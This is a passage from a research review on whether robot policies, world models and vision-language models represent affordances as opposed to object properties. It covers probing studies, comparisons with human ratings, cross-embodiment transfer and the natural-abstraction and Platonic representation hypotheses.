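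So far, these experiments provide little evidence that ordinary prediction makes a model store mass or drag as a lasting property of an object. The models represent the effects on motion that their targets require, and they usually need extra targets or inputs to represent how an object would respond to a different push. But PokeWorld's models have only about five million parameters, and larger ones may do better.

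### Comparing objects with the robot

Zhao and colleagues make the most direct comparison, because they probed the same encoders for information about both the robot and the object it was handling. They replayed demonstrations from simulated benchmarks and fitted linear probes to encoders that had never been trained on those benchmarks. The table gives R² for three of the encoders. Wan2.2 was trained to reconstruct pixels, and V-JEPA 2.1 was trained to predict latents. E2EWAM is Zhao and colleagues' own world action model, which started from V-JEPA 2.1 and was trained on about 6,400 hours of robot and human recordings. RoboTwin is a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, used here with randomised scenes.

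| Benchmark | Quantity | Wan2.2 | V-JEPA 2.1 | E2EWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | End of the arm | 0.826 | 0.986 | 0.995 |
| LIBERO | Arm joints | 0.330 | 0.889 | 0.936 |
| LIBERO | Gripper joints | 0.294 | 0.875 | 0.934 |
| LIBERO | Object position | 0.972 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| RoboTwin | End of the arm | 0.100 | 0.808 | 0.850 |
| RoboTwin | Arm joints | 0.076 | 0.690 | 0.728 |
| RoboTwin | Gripper joints | 0.047 | 0.581 | 0.601 |
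| RoboTwin | Object position | 0.157 | 0.408 | 0.431 |

On LIBERO, every encoder in the table appears to represent the object better than the robot. On RoboTwin, V-JEPA 2.1 and E2EWAM show the reverse, with their lowest scores on the object. Both halves of the table cover the same encoders, so the reversal must come from the scenes and the probes fitted to them.

This can happen because R² measures the probe's squared error relative to the total variance of the quantity. Suppose the object's average position differs between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 cm, but its position varies by only 1 cm within each task. A probe that identifies the task and outputs that task's average position would have an R² of 0.99 without locating the object, because its error variance is 1 cm² out of a total of 101 cm². If the position also varied by 10 cm within each task, the same probe would score only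 0.5. LIBERO scenes vary little, so robot policies can succeed there by moving to remembered positions. This lack of variation may also partly explain the object scores near 0.99.

Unequal variance also distorts comparisons of R² between variables in the same benchmark. A root-mean-square error of 1 cm gives an R² of 0.99 for an object position with a standard deviation of 10 cm, but 0.75 for a gripper opening with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The gripper looks harder to read even though the probe is equally accurate in centimetres.

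The same problem affects Zhao and colleagues' comparison of training targets. They trained small copies of their model with different targets and probed them on LIBERO. The copy trained only to output movements had an R² of 0.953 for the object's position and 0.493 for the arm joints, the opposite of what we would expect if training on actions favoured the robot's own body. Adding the prediction of future latents raised these to 0.995 and 0.893. R² rose far more for the arm joints, but the unexplained variance fell more for the object (89%) than for the joints (79%). Prediction helped with both, but we can't tell from R² alone which it helped more.

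Zhao and colleagues probed for the position of the manipulated object. An object's position is an agent-independent property, but the task determines which object is probed, so the choice of object reflects a planned action. Once the gripper holds the object, a probe can also predict the object's position from the gripper's.

A fairer comparison would report errors in centimetres and degrees, and score each quantity within a single task while the object is at rest and away from the hand. Adding the object's width to the labels would bring the test closer to measuring graspability.

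## Does the representation change when the body changes?

The probing studies of robot policies and world models didn't change the robot's body, so they couldn't separate affordances from fixed properties such as width. Studies that ask people and models what a given body could do in a scene come closer, as do studies that train a single policy on recordings of several robots, or of robots and people.

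### Ways of moving through a photograph

Clemens Bartnik, Iris Groen and colleagues compared people, brains and networks in *Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior* (2025). Participants looked at photographs of places and chose how they could move there: by walking, cycling, driving, swimming, boating or climbing. *Humans and CNNs see differently* (Bartnik and Groen, 2023) describes the design of an early version of the study, which used 231 photographs of indoor, natural and built outdoor places without prominent objects, people or animals. In an online survey, about 22 people labelled each photograph for its possible actions, and similar numbers labelled its objects, materials, global properties and type of place.

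Twelve people then viewed 90 of the photographs in a brain scanner, six times under each of three instructions. They had to label the possible actions, label the objects, or do an unrelated task at the centre of the screen.

The researchers compared these kinds of data using representational similarity analysis. With 90 photographs, there are 90 × 89 / 2 = 4,005 pairs. For each pair, the researchers calculate how much the two photographs differ in people's ratings, in the response of a brain region and in the activity of a network layer, which gives three lists of 4,005 differences. If the lists for the ratings and the layer correlate strongly, the layer's activity is similar for places that allow similar actions. A lake and an indoor swimming pool should then produce similar activity in the layer, although they are very different places.

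In the 2023 data, possible actions had an average correlation of 0.30 with the other labelled properties, compared with 0.61 among those other properties. Three brain regions that respond to scenes matched the ratings of possible actions better than any other ratings. By contrast, three networks trained to classify scenes matched every kind of rating to some extent, but matched possible actions much less than the rest.

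The 2025 study found that objects, materials, type of place and global properties could not account for the brain's signal for possible actions, which was present whichever task people did in the scanner. Networks trained for a range of other visual tasks again matched possible actions less well than objects. Training networks directly on affordance labels brought them closer to people's ratings, as did using language embeddings centred on affordances, but no model matched the ratings fully. In the University of Amsterdam's *What the human brain can do that AI can't* (2025), Groen says the specially trained models' internal calculations still did not match the brain patterns. *Temporal misalignment in scene perception* (2025), a follow-up using scalp electrodes, found that the brain's affordance signal appeared within 200 milliseconds, but the networks mostly matched earlier responses to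 simple image features.

These ratings describe what an ordinary human body can do, and that body never varied. "Swimmable" therefore applies to nearly the same scenes as "contains open water", so a signal for one is hard to tell from a signal for the other. Bartnik and colleagues could rule out a property as the explanation only if participants had labelled it.

A low correlation is also weak evidence that a network lacks the information, because this analysis counts every unit in a layer equally. If 10 units out of 1,000 responded to swimmable water, they might contribute only about 1% of the difference between two photographs, even though a linear probe could read swimmability from them perfectly.

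Groen says the models are weak because "they only exist in a computer". But the networks trained on affordance labels improved without a body, so at least part of the gap seems to come from the training task.

### Cats and elephants

People can imagine having a different body. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Body size as a metric for the affordable world*, showed participants nine objects at a time and asked which of them afforded a certain action, such as sitting. The study covered 14 actions and 24 objects, in size classes averaging from 17 cm to 53 m. For each object and action, it recorded the percentage of participants who said the object afforded that action. For example, 88% agreed that a hammer affords grasping.

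Objects in neighbouring size classes had similar lists of actions, with correlations above 0.45, except between the classes averaging 77 cm and 146 cm, where the correlation fell to about zero. Participants mostly chose hand actions, such as grasping and throwing, for objects below this break and whole-body actions, such as sitting and standing, for objects above it.

Feng and colleagues then asked one new group to imagine being as small as a cat and another to imagine being as large as an elephant. The objects were the same. In the cat group, the break moved down by one size class. In the elephant group, it seemed to move up by two or three classes, but this shift was not statistically significant (p = 0.099 and 0.069 in the two comparisons).

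The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received the names of the objects instead of pictures. Their answers had a break in the same place as people's, but it was weaker. The drop was significant for GPT-4 (p = 0.046) and not quite significant for GPT-3.5 (p = 0.061). Two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, had no clear break.

One reviewer of Feng and colleagues' paper objected that 24 objects are very few, that the researchers hadn't explained in enough detail how they chose them, and that size correlates with other things that could shape the answers. The same reviewer rejected the claim that body size causes the break, because a different group of people imagined each body and the groups might have differed from the start. Feng and colleagues had also scanned the brains of 12 people and found a response to possible actions for a bottle and a football but not for a bed and a piano. The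 reviewers regarded this as a pilot study at best, and Feng and colleagues now call the evidence preliminary.

Another reviewer objected that most writing about actions describes what people do, so ChatGPT's break might only reflect the statistics of that writing. Feng and colleagues largely agreed. They had wanted to know whether language alone could produce a break, and they accepted that such a break doesn't show a human-like ability to represent affordances.

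The objection is hard to answer when the questions concern a human body, because a model trained on enough sentences about people throwing balls and sitting on sofas can answer correctly without comparing any sizes. Questions about bodies that few people have written about are a better test.

### Describing a robot to a model

*Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies* (Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 on six imagined versions of a small cylindrical robot, which could scoop, push, lift, cut, pick or collect things. The scooping robot can take objects from the ground if they weigh less than 1 kg and are no wider than 30 cm. Each model received a description of the robot and an image, and had to list the objects in view and what the robot could do with them. The images covered 100 kinds of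 object, 86 of them in synthetic pictures and videos, and people had labelled the correct answers.

Gemini did best on the six robots, with an average F1 score (the measure used for the Sokoban probes) of 0.5. The models mostly erred by leaving out things a robot could do, but for lifting and cutting they tended to include things it couldn't. The lifting robot can lift only what it can get underneath, but GPT and Claude listed objects lying on the ground. The cutting robot's description limited it to paper, plastic and wood, but the models also listed screwdrivers and pots of paint.

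Jones and colleagues compared these results with answers about a humanoid robot that had "the same capabilities as a human". For the humanoid, Claude scored 0.53, GPT 0.51 and Gemini 0.36. The models often proposed reasonable actions that were not among the three labels for this robot, such as throwing a tennis ball, and they rarely mentioned pushing. They did much better on pushing when the robot was built for it. Jones and colleagues conclude that a short physical description makes a model's answers reflect the robot's abilities.

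But the pushing robot's description, unlike the humanoid's, includes the word "push", so the models may have taken the verb from the prompt. Their errors with the lifting robot also suggest this, since they used the right verb but ignored the condition attached to it. A stricter test would keep the verb and change one number, such as reducing the scoop's limit from 30 cm to 20 cm. A model that takes the body into account should then exclude the objects between 20 and 30 cm wide and keep the rest.

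Changing the person instead of the robot has had little effect so far. In *Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models*, Farzulla (2026) asked two models to answer as an adult observer, a chef, a security professional or a wheelchair user. For each of 48 photographs, the models named three visible objects and one use for each object. Farzulla repeated every request with a second wording and a second random seed, then measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The table gives the average distances, where 0 means no difference.

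| Model | Between roles | Between wordings | Between random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.315 | 0.300 | 0.295 |
| LLaVA 13B | 0.284 | 0.311 | 0.341 |

LLaVA's answers changed less when it was given a new role than when it received the same request with a different seed. Qwen's answers changed slightly more when the role changed than when the request was reworded, but the difference is barely distinguishable from zero. The measure was sensitive enough, since answers about different photographs were about 0.86 apart.

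Farzulla has withdrawn the interpretations based on figures in an earlier version of the paper, which reported that roles changed the answers a great deal. The analysis behind those figures counted an empty list as sharing no words with any other answer, and 363 of the 3,213 usable answers from the main model were empty lists, mostly under the chef's prompt.

Even a good model should show only a small effect of role in much of this test, because the prompt allowed ordinary uses, and a cup holds coffee for a wheelchair user too. Of the four roles, only the wheelchair user implies a different way of moving. Questions about a flight of stairs or a high shelf would reveal that difference.

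*The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text* (Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models fell short of people at describing affordances even for the ordinary human body. The study compared 18 models with 2,043 people on 40 unpublished photographs. Three of the 15 tasks concerned affordances: listing what one might do in the scene, telling a blind person how to walk through it, and describing where one could sit. The models came close to people at naming objects and types of place but not at these three tasks. Better prompts, explicit spatial information and newer models, including 2025 releases such as GPT-5-mini, didn't close the gap.

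Rosenberg and colleagues also searched collections of image captions and found few descriptions of what a person could do in a scene. People seldom write down what is obvious to anyone with a body, which may explain both this scarcity and the models' weakness. However, the score measures how closely a model's answers resemble human ones, so a model could score lower for identifying a usable seat that nobody else mentioned.

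### Sitting down on nothing

In the tests so far, a model's mistakes had no consequences. *HumanCLAW* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine vision-language models a simulated human body to control. Every half-second, the model receives the view from the body's camera and a text record of its recent decisions, then picks one of eight skills, such as walking a certain distance, turning by a certain angle or sitting at a certain height. A separate program produces the movement, and the simulator keeps the body balanced, so failures come mainly from the model's choices.

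The models had to find an object in a house, walk up to it and, if it was a bed, couch or toilet, sit on it. Gemini 3.1 did best, but although it found the object in 64.9% of episodes and reached it in 42.4%, it sat on it in only 16.8% of the episodes that required sitting.

Li and colleagues used fixed rules to assign a cause to each failure across the nine models. After finding the object, the models failed to reach it 68% of the time. In 34% of these cases, the body had arrived but kept going, or was stuck against an obstacle while the model kept sending it forwards. In another 30%, the model stopped too far away and treated the task as done.

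The models reached a seat in 726 episodes and failed to sit on it in 513 of them. In 58% of these failures, the body sat down on empty air. In 14% it sat on the wrong thing, and in 9% it sat down correctly but then moved off the seat. In the remaining 19%, it stood in front of the seat and never started to sit down.

Li and colleagues conclude that the models lack "embodied self-awareness". The models usually recognised the couch once it was in view. Most of their errors were about agent-relative properties, such as how far away the couch was or whether it was behind the body. These errors led the models to misjudge what the body could do from where it stood, so they also got affordances wrong. Under Khetarpal and colleagues' definition, "go to the couch and sit on it" can be an affordance from across the room, but "sit down now" is one only if the seat is directly behind the body.

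The models receive no joint angles and no signal when the body touches something. A person about to sit on a couch has to face away from it, so a model has to infer where the couch is from its earlier decisions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the interface causes part of the problem. They also used the same body throughout, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would adjust to shorter legs.

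A further test suggests that asking the models about a proposed movement may bring out information that did not guide their original choice. Before each movement, a short separate prompt checks the proposed skill, for instance by asking whether the body would walk into something. In 100 episodes with the open model Gemma 4, removing this check reduced the share of objects reached from 27% to 2% and successful sitting from 18.9% to zero.

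### Answers and internal activity

Apart from the Amsterdam comparison of ratings, brains and networks, these tests measured what models say or do, not what their activity encodes. If GPT-5 leaves a pebble off the scooping robot's list, its activity may not encode that the pebble fits the scoop, or it may encode this without the model using it in its answer. A model may also call a cup graspable because the two words often occur together, without having compared the cup with a hand. Farzulla similarly notes that the role experiment didn't measure internal activity, so it can't show how the models arrived at their answers.

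Models without a body are convenient for testing this, because a researcher can change the body described in the prompt by editing one number. Unlike swapping grippers, this leaves the image the same. The researcher could set the scoop's limit to 10, 20 and 30 cm, record the model's internal activity for objects of many widths, and look for a signal whose threshold changes with the limit. As with two grippers, high probe accuracy wouldn't show that the model compares width with the limit, since the probe could subtract one from the other itself.

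An intervention would then have to show that the model uses the signal. Switching the signal on for a 25 cm object should add that object to the list for a 20 cm scoop without changing the model's estimate of the object's width.

### Human hands and robot grippers

Developers who train a policy on many different bodies hope that much of its representation will stay the same across them, so that a robot can learn from recordings of other robots or of people.

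Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained Physical Intelligence's π0.5 further on a mixture of robot recordings and 14 hours of human video. The people wore head cameras and, in some recordings, wrist cameras. Software tracked 17 points on each hand and converted some of them into the position and orientation of an imaginary gripper, so the model learned to predict movements in the same form for people and robots. It also learned to predict a short description of the current step. The training objective did not reward it for representing people and robots alike. It learned to open and close the gripper only from the robot recordings, because the openness of a human hand is hard to measure.

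Each test included something that only the human videos had shown. Adding these videos raised the robot's success rate at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home from 32% to 71%, and at tidying the top of a dresser from 25% to 50%. Its score for clearing a table with new kinds of objects on it rose from 53 to 63. In the robot recordings, eggs went into cartons in no particular order, while people in the human videos sorted them by colour. Adding the human videos raised the robot's sorting accuracy from 57% to 78%. The videos helped only after the model had trained on sufficiently diverse scenes, tasks and robots.

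Kareer and colleagues looked for an explanation in the last layer of the vision-language part. They averaged its activity over all tokens and used t-SNE to plot the results in two dimensions, placing similar activity close together. Without pretraining, human and robot data formed separate clusters. As pretraining became more diverse, the clusters overlapped more and the robot performed better. Kareer and colleagues conclude that diverse pretraining produces "embodiment-agnostic" representations.

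The map is weaker evidence than that phrase suggests. It mostly preserves which points are neighbours, so it can hide a small but consistent difference between human and robot data. Training a linear probe to tell them apart would be a simple way to check for one. The map also leaves out the action expert, where the model's processing may well depend on whether it is moving a gripper or predicting a hand. Nor does the map show what the two kinds of data have in common, which could be the kitchen, the positions of the eggs, the next step of the task or the path of the hand.

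If a layer's activity does not change with the body, the layer cannot encode any affordance that differs between bodies. If z(x, b) is the layer's activity when body b is in scene x, this means that z(x, hand) = z(x, gripper) for every scene x, so any prediction computed from z alone is the same for both bodies. If the hand can pick up a certain melon and the gripper can't, a prediction of whether the body can pick it up must be wrong for one of them. The layer could still encode the melon's width, and a later layer could compare that width with how wide the gripper opens.

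These experiments can't show that π0.5 works this way, because people and the robot could both handle the test objects, such as eggs and spice jars. A signal for "this body can grasp that jar" would therefore have been active for both bodies, and would have overlapped on the map just as a signal for the jar's width would.

### Targets that different robots share

Developers can also encourage a shared representation by choosing what a policy has to predict. *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (Sridhar, Gao et al., 2026) trained a small VLA on simulated kitchen tasks with three robot arms, then adapted it to three new robots with 50 demonstrations per task. Besides movements, the policy learned to output up to three descriptions as text: boxes around the objects it should handle, phrases such as "move left and down", and the gripper's upcoming path across the image.

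All three descriptions improved transfer. The gripper's path generally helped most, followed by the phrases and then the boxes. The path and the phrases describe planned actions, and a box gives an object's position in the image, so none of the three describes an affordance. The object's position is agent-independent as long as the camera stays still, although the task determines which objects get a box.

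Different robots can easily share a path because it doesn't describe their joints. Two arms with differently arranged joints can both carry a mug from the counter to the sink along the same line. The simulated robots also received commands as hand displacements, so the controller had already handled many of the differences between the arms.

The descriptions helped most when the policy also had data from other robots. On every task except turning on a tap, using all three raised success by about 5 percentage points when the policy trained only on the new robot. The gain was 15 points when it had also trained on 900 demonstrations per task from the other arms, and 19 points with 3,000. Once trained, the policy did about as well when it skipped the descriptions and output only movements, so most of the benefit must have come from how the descriptions shaped the network during training. Sridhar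 and colleagues measured success rates, not internal activity, so what the network came to represent is still unknown.

Transfer was weakest for the Panda arm with its own gripper, a type missing from the earlier data. The path alone worked better than all three descriptions together, but the policy still did much worse than one trained on plenty of data from that robot. The new gripper's appearance or finger shape seems a better explanation than a difference in which objects fit. That difference is unlikely to be the problem because the Panda's gripper opens to about 8 cm, nearly the same as the 8.5 cm gripper on two of the training arms.

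In *Cross-Embodied Affordance Transfer through Learning Affordance Equivalences*, Aktas, Nagai and colleagues (2024) designed a network to share representations between robots. Their model combines an object, an action and the action's effect into a single vector. It can generate the effect from an object and an action, or an action from an object and a desired effect. Two robots that achieve the same effect by different movements can share a vector, so one robot's action can be substituted for the other's. This is closer to Khetarpal and colleagues' definition of an affordance, which also compares an action with its result. But the researchers designed the network to link objects, actions and effects, so it isn't evidence that an ordinary policy learns to link them.

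### What could a body-invariant feature be?

If a probe finds a feature in a policy, and that feature is the same for every robot in the training data, it could represent an object property, such as a box's width. It could also represent an effect on the object, such as "the box is about to rise", or an affordance common to all the training robots, such as "any of these grippers can hold this box".

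To tell these apart, researchers need grippers that differ in what they can hold. Sridhar and colleagues' simulation already has two, one that opens to 14 cm on one of the training arms and the 8.5 cm gripper on the other two. The table shows how four signals would respond if a researcher mounted each gripper on the same arm and the robot attempted a lift only when it could succeed. The instruction is "lift the box" except where it changes in the last column.

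| Signal | 4 cm box becomes 7 cm (8.5 cm gripper) | 7 cm box becomes 11 cm (14 cm gripper) | Gripper goes from 14 to 8.5 cm (11 cm box) | "Lift the box" becomes "push the box" (7 cm box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the box | Changes | Changes | Same | Same |
| Planned effect: the box will rise | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Shared affordance: both grippers can hold the box | Same | Changes | Same | Same |
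| Affordance: this gripper can hold the box | Same | Same | Changes | Same |

If the researcher swaps grippers only in front of a 7 cm box, which both can lift, the planned effect and the ordinary affordance can look body-invariant. This is the case in Kareer and colleagues' tests. Swapping grippers in front of the 11 cm box changes both signals but not the width or the shared affordance. The first column then separates the width from the shared affordance.

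A third gripper would test whether the shared feature encodes the boxes' width or only their shared affordance. Suppose it opens to 5.5 cm, so it can hold the 4 cm box but not the 7 cm one. A researcher could freeze the layers that contain the feature and train only the later ones on a few attempts with the new gripper. If the frozen layers encode width, the later layers only need to learn a new threshold. If the frozen layers encode only the shared affordance, they produce the same activity for both boxes, and training the later layers cannot teach the robot which one it can lift.

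This test works best on policies trained with only a few grippers, because many different limits would together reveal the width.

Training only on successful demonstrations also does little to make a policy represent the limit. Failed attempts from the simulator could therefore provide training data for a second copy of the policy, as well as labels for the probes.

Activation patching could then test whether the policy uses the feature. While the small gripper faces the 11 cm box, the researcher would overwrite part of a middle layer with activity recorded when the large gripper faced the same box. If the feature is body-invariant, the robot's behavior should not change. The researcher would then do the same with activity recorded when the small gripper faced a 7 cm box. If the robot now tries to lift the 11 cm box, the feature affects its behavior, and a lack of change after the first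 patch can't be due to the policy not using that part of the layer.

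## Can human concepts be matched to agent-relative features?

Suppose a robot with an 8 cm gripper represents the things on a table only by whether it can pick them up. A slim cup, a marker pen and a banana produce one pattern of activity, while a wide mug and a melon produce another. A person who asks for "the cups" means the slim cup and the wide mug. No feature in the robot's representation matches that word, because the robot can pick up the slim cup but not the wide mug.

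The person's concept of a cup also depends partly on the human body. A cup is something a human can lift with one hand and drink from, and its handle suits human fingers. In Feng and colleagues' study, people who imagined being as small as a cat gave different answers about what objects afford. So if "cup" matches none of the robot's features, the mismatch may be between two agents with different bodies rather than between an agent and the world. The concept "width" is easier to share because width doesn't depend on the agent.

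### When a concept is recoverable

Write F(x) for the features that a network produces for an object x, and C(x) for the person's label. The concept is recoverable if some rule turns the features into the right label for every object. Such a rule exists exactly when

F(x) = F(y) implies C(x) = C(y)

for every pair of objects. The features have to differ wherever the concept differs. If two objects have the same features but different labels, any rule must get one of them wrong. If there is no such pair, the rule can simply be a list that gives the label for each pattern of features.

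Suppose a network stores whether a cup would fit each of three grippers, which open to 6, 8 and 12 cm.

| Width of the cup | 6 cm gripper | 8 cm gripper | 12 cm gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 cm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 to 8 cm | No | Yes | Yes |
| 8 to 12 cm | No | No | Yes |
| Over 12 cm | No | No | No |

The answers "no, no, yes" mean the cup is between 8 and 12 cm wide. A person can recover the concept "wider than 8 cm" from these features, but not "wider than 10 cm". With only the 8 cm gripper, a 4 cm cup and a 7 cm cup have the same features, so no probe could tell them apart.

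Whether a concept is recoverable also depends on which objects the robot encounters. In a kitchen with only 5 cm cups and 10 cm bowls, the single feature "fits my gripper" can identify exactly the cups if the gripper opens wide enough for the cups but not the bowls. The feature would no longer match the concept if the kitchen also had a 10 cm mug, which is a cup too wide for the gripper.

A concept may be hard to extract even when a model's features contain enough information to determine it. In Othello-GPT, whether a disc is black can be worked out from whether it belongs to the current player ("mine") and whose turn it is, but a linear probe can't combine the two.

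Translating object properties into agent-relative features is often easier than translating in the other direction. A cup's width and a gripper's opening are enough to work out whether the cup fits, but knowing only that it fits isn't enough to work out its width.

### Natural abstractions

One reason to expect a match is John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. According to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the information about a system that matters far away is usually much simpler than the system itself. A gas contains vast numbers of molecules, but its temperature summarises most of what one part of it reveals about another. The hypothesis is that human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that many different learners will arrive at the same ones. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, separates the claim that many systems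 learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical account of what those abstractions are, and either could be true without the other.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a condition under which one agent's concept must be a function of another's. Two agents make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different internal variables, called latents. Both latents must satisfy mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent is known. The first agent's latent is then guaranteed to be a function of the second's, whichever mediating latent the second agent uses, if and only if the first agent's latent also satisfies redundancy. A latent satisfies redundancy if it can be worked out from either observation alone. One that meets both conditions is called a natural latent.

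Redundancy is enough because anything one can work out from either observation alone is information that the two observations share. The second agent's latent accounts for everything the observations share, so it must contain that information too. Redundancy is also necessary because the second agent could use X₁ itself as its latent. The first agent's latent would then have to be a function of X₁, and by the same argument it must also be a function of X₂.

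Suppose X₁ and X₂ are photographs of a cup from two cameras, each sharp enough to show the cup's width, and the photographs have nothing else in common. Width is then a natural latent, and any agent that fully explains why the photographs agree must have enough information to determine it, whatever its body. Now let X₁ and X₂ be the results of two attempts to grasp the cup with the 8 cm gripper, which succeeds whenever the cup fits. Each result shows only whether the cup fits, so graspability is the natural latent. A person who thinks in widths can work out the robot's concept of graspability, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot can work out the width.

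Wentworth and Lorell's own example has the same structure. Someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes the majority side, heads or tails, in each batch. The majority is nearly always the same in both, so it is approximately redundant. The theorem implies that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits of uncertainty. But the majority shows only whether the bias is probably above or below one half, much as graspability shows only whether a width is above or below 8 cm.

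The theorem therefore supports shared concepts most strongly for networks that must model how different views of a scene relate to each other. A world model trained on several cameras comes closer to meeting this condition than a robot policy, which only has to output a movement.

*Abstractions are not Natural*, an online critique, argues that learners share abstractions only when they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. In its main example, an agent moves a cursor around a 6 × 6 grid of pixels and can turn each one black or white. One agent earns points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Another earns points for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the middle 4 × 4 square. On this view, if both have to use short programs, the first should divide the grid into top and bottom, and the second into rim and middle.

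These two sets of concepts fail the recoverability condition completely, because knowing whether a pixel is on the rim doesn't help predict which half it is in. The rim has 20 pixels, 10 in each half, and the middle has 16, 8 in each half. However, this is a thought experiment, and both agents also know the cursor's exact position, so an observer could compute either division from that.

A defender of the hypothesis, replying to the critique, accepted that a failure to converge under different goals or constraints would be among the clearest evidence against it. But the defender expects full convergence only among agents with general-purpose abilities. Narrower agents would use only some of a discrete set of natural abstractions, so a robot that sorts objects only by whether they fit its gripper is too narrow to refute this version of the hypothesis. Affordances are hard to reconcile with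 a discrete set, because a gripper can open to 8 cm, 8.1 cm or anything in between, and each width divides objects slightly differently. Perhaps the natural abstraction is the relation "fits in a given gripper", with the width as a variable. In that case, a network trained with one gripper would have learned only one instance of the relation.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, make a related claim about neural networks. They propose that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They give three reasons:

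- Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few.
- A larger network is more likely to be able to express the best representation.
- Training favours simple solutions, and more strongly in larger networks.

To measure similarity, Huh and colleagues take each item in a dataset, find its k nearest neighbours in each of two networks, and calculate the share of neighbours in common. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks were more similar to one another. They also compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. Better language models were more similar to vision models, although the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

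Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument assumes that every observation corresponds to exactly one event, so that no information is lost. Grasping breaks this assumption, because a 5 cm cup and a 7 cm cup give the same result. They suggest that when observations lose information, two representations can align only up to the amount of information their inputs share. If cup widths are spread evenly from 4 to 12 cm, the result from an 8 cm gripper provides 1 bit of information about the width, and the results from all three grippers in the table provide 1.5 bits. Identifying which 1 cm interval contains the width takes 3 bits. Huh and colleagues also exclude special-purpose systems, which may rely on shortcuts, and say that they haven't yet seen the same convergence in robotics.

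Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that two statistical effects had exaggerated the convergence. Some common measures give unrelated networks a score above zero, and the score rises with the number of units per layer. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two with 40 layers each have 1,600.

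Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which image went with which caption and counting only similarity beyond what the shuffled pairs produced. The apparent convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared. Networks still placed the same items near each other, but the distances between items did not match. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that earlier comparisons of local and global similarity changed both the scale and the kind of structure at once.

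Agreement about neighbours can also hide the difference between an affordance and a property. Suppose two networks represent 80 cups whose widths run from just above 4 cm to just below 12 cm in steps of 1 mm. One network spaces the cups evenly by width. The other keeps the same order but leaves a wide gap at 8 cm, where the cups stop fitting its gripper. If we compare each cup's ten nearest neighbours, only the five cups on each side of the gap have different ones, so the networks score 0.96 even though only one of them separates graspable cups from ungraspable ones.

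*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) instead proposes that networks align because they have similar inputs, outputs, objectives and data, and that differences in any of these lead to different representations. Human and robot data overlapped in the policy that Kareer and colleagues trained, which fits both hypotheses, since hands and grippers could hold all the test objects. The hypotheses make different predictions about robots that do the same varied tasks with very different hands. If networks converge on a model of reality, the hands should affect the representations less as the number of tasks grows, whereas the Umwelt account predicts that they will continue to matter. There is little evidence so far, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in models that predict the effects of actions as largely unexplored.

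### Instructions in BabyAI

In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) compared an acting agent directly with language models. They trained networks in BabyAI, a simulated grid world with coloured balls, boxes and keys, to follow written instructions by imitating a program that could carry them out. The representations of words started out identical, so the networks learned everything about the sentences from the actions that went with them. The 108 instructions combined six verb phrases (such as "pick up" and "avoid"), three kinds of object and six colours.

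Milano and Nolfi took the 128 numbers with which a network summarised each instruction, found the instruction's 15 nearest neighbours, and compared them with its nearest neighbours in other models. They report in their text that 70% to 73% of the neighbours were the same for the language models Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, with a similar figure for BLIP, which was trained on captioned images. Their detailed averages are slightly lower, at 66% to 70%. The overlap was 31% for CLIP, also trained on captioned images, and 35% for the older language model BERT. Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek shared 83% to 93% of neighbours with each other.

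The result looks weaker when we compare fewer neighbours. The table's last column gives the expected overlap for two models that have the same 21 neighbours for each sentence but rank them in unrelated orders.

| Neighbours compared | Agent and the four closest models | Agent and random vectors | Same group of 21, unrelated orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04–0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.24–0.25 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
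| 10 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| 15 | 0.66–0.70 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

The close fit suggests that the agent and the language models mostly share a coarse grouping of the sentences. Repeated words could produce this grouping, because each instruction has the same verb phrase as 17 others and the same colour as another 17. Milano and Nolfi used random vectors and shuffled sentences to show that the overlap was well above chance, but neither control keeps the repeated words. Comparing the agent with a list of the words in each sentence would show how much of the overlap the repeated words explain.

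Milano and Nolfi also rotated the agent's representations to fit each language model's as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch was 0.75 to 0.80 for the best three models, compared with about 1 for random vectors. So the detailed geometry differed a great deal, in line with what Gröger and colleagues found for vision and language.

Milano and Nolfi conclude that language, vision and action lead to partly shared semantic structures. But they compared summaries of sentences, which the network computes before combining them with what the agent sees, and not representations of objects, positions or possible actions. The instructions also include picking up every kind of object in every colour, so none of the words refers to something the agent can't lift. An agent that could lift keys but not boxes would better test whether an agent's abilities make its concepts differ from ours.

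### Verbs and action codes

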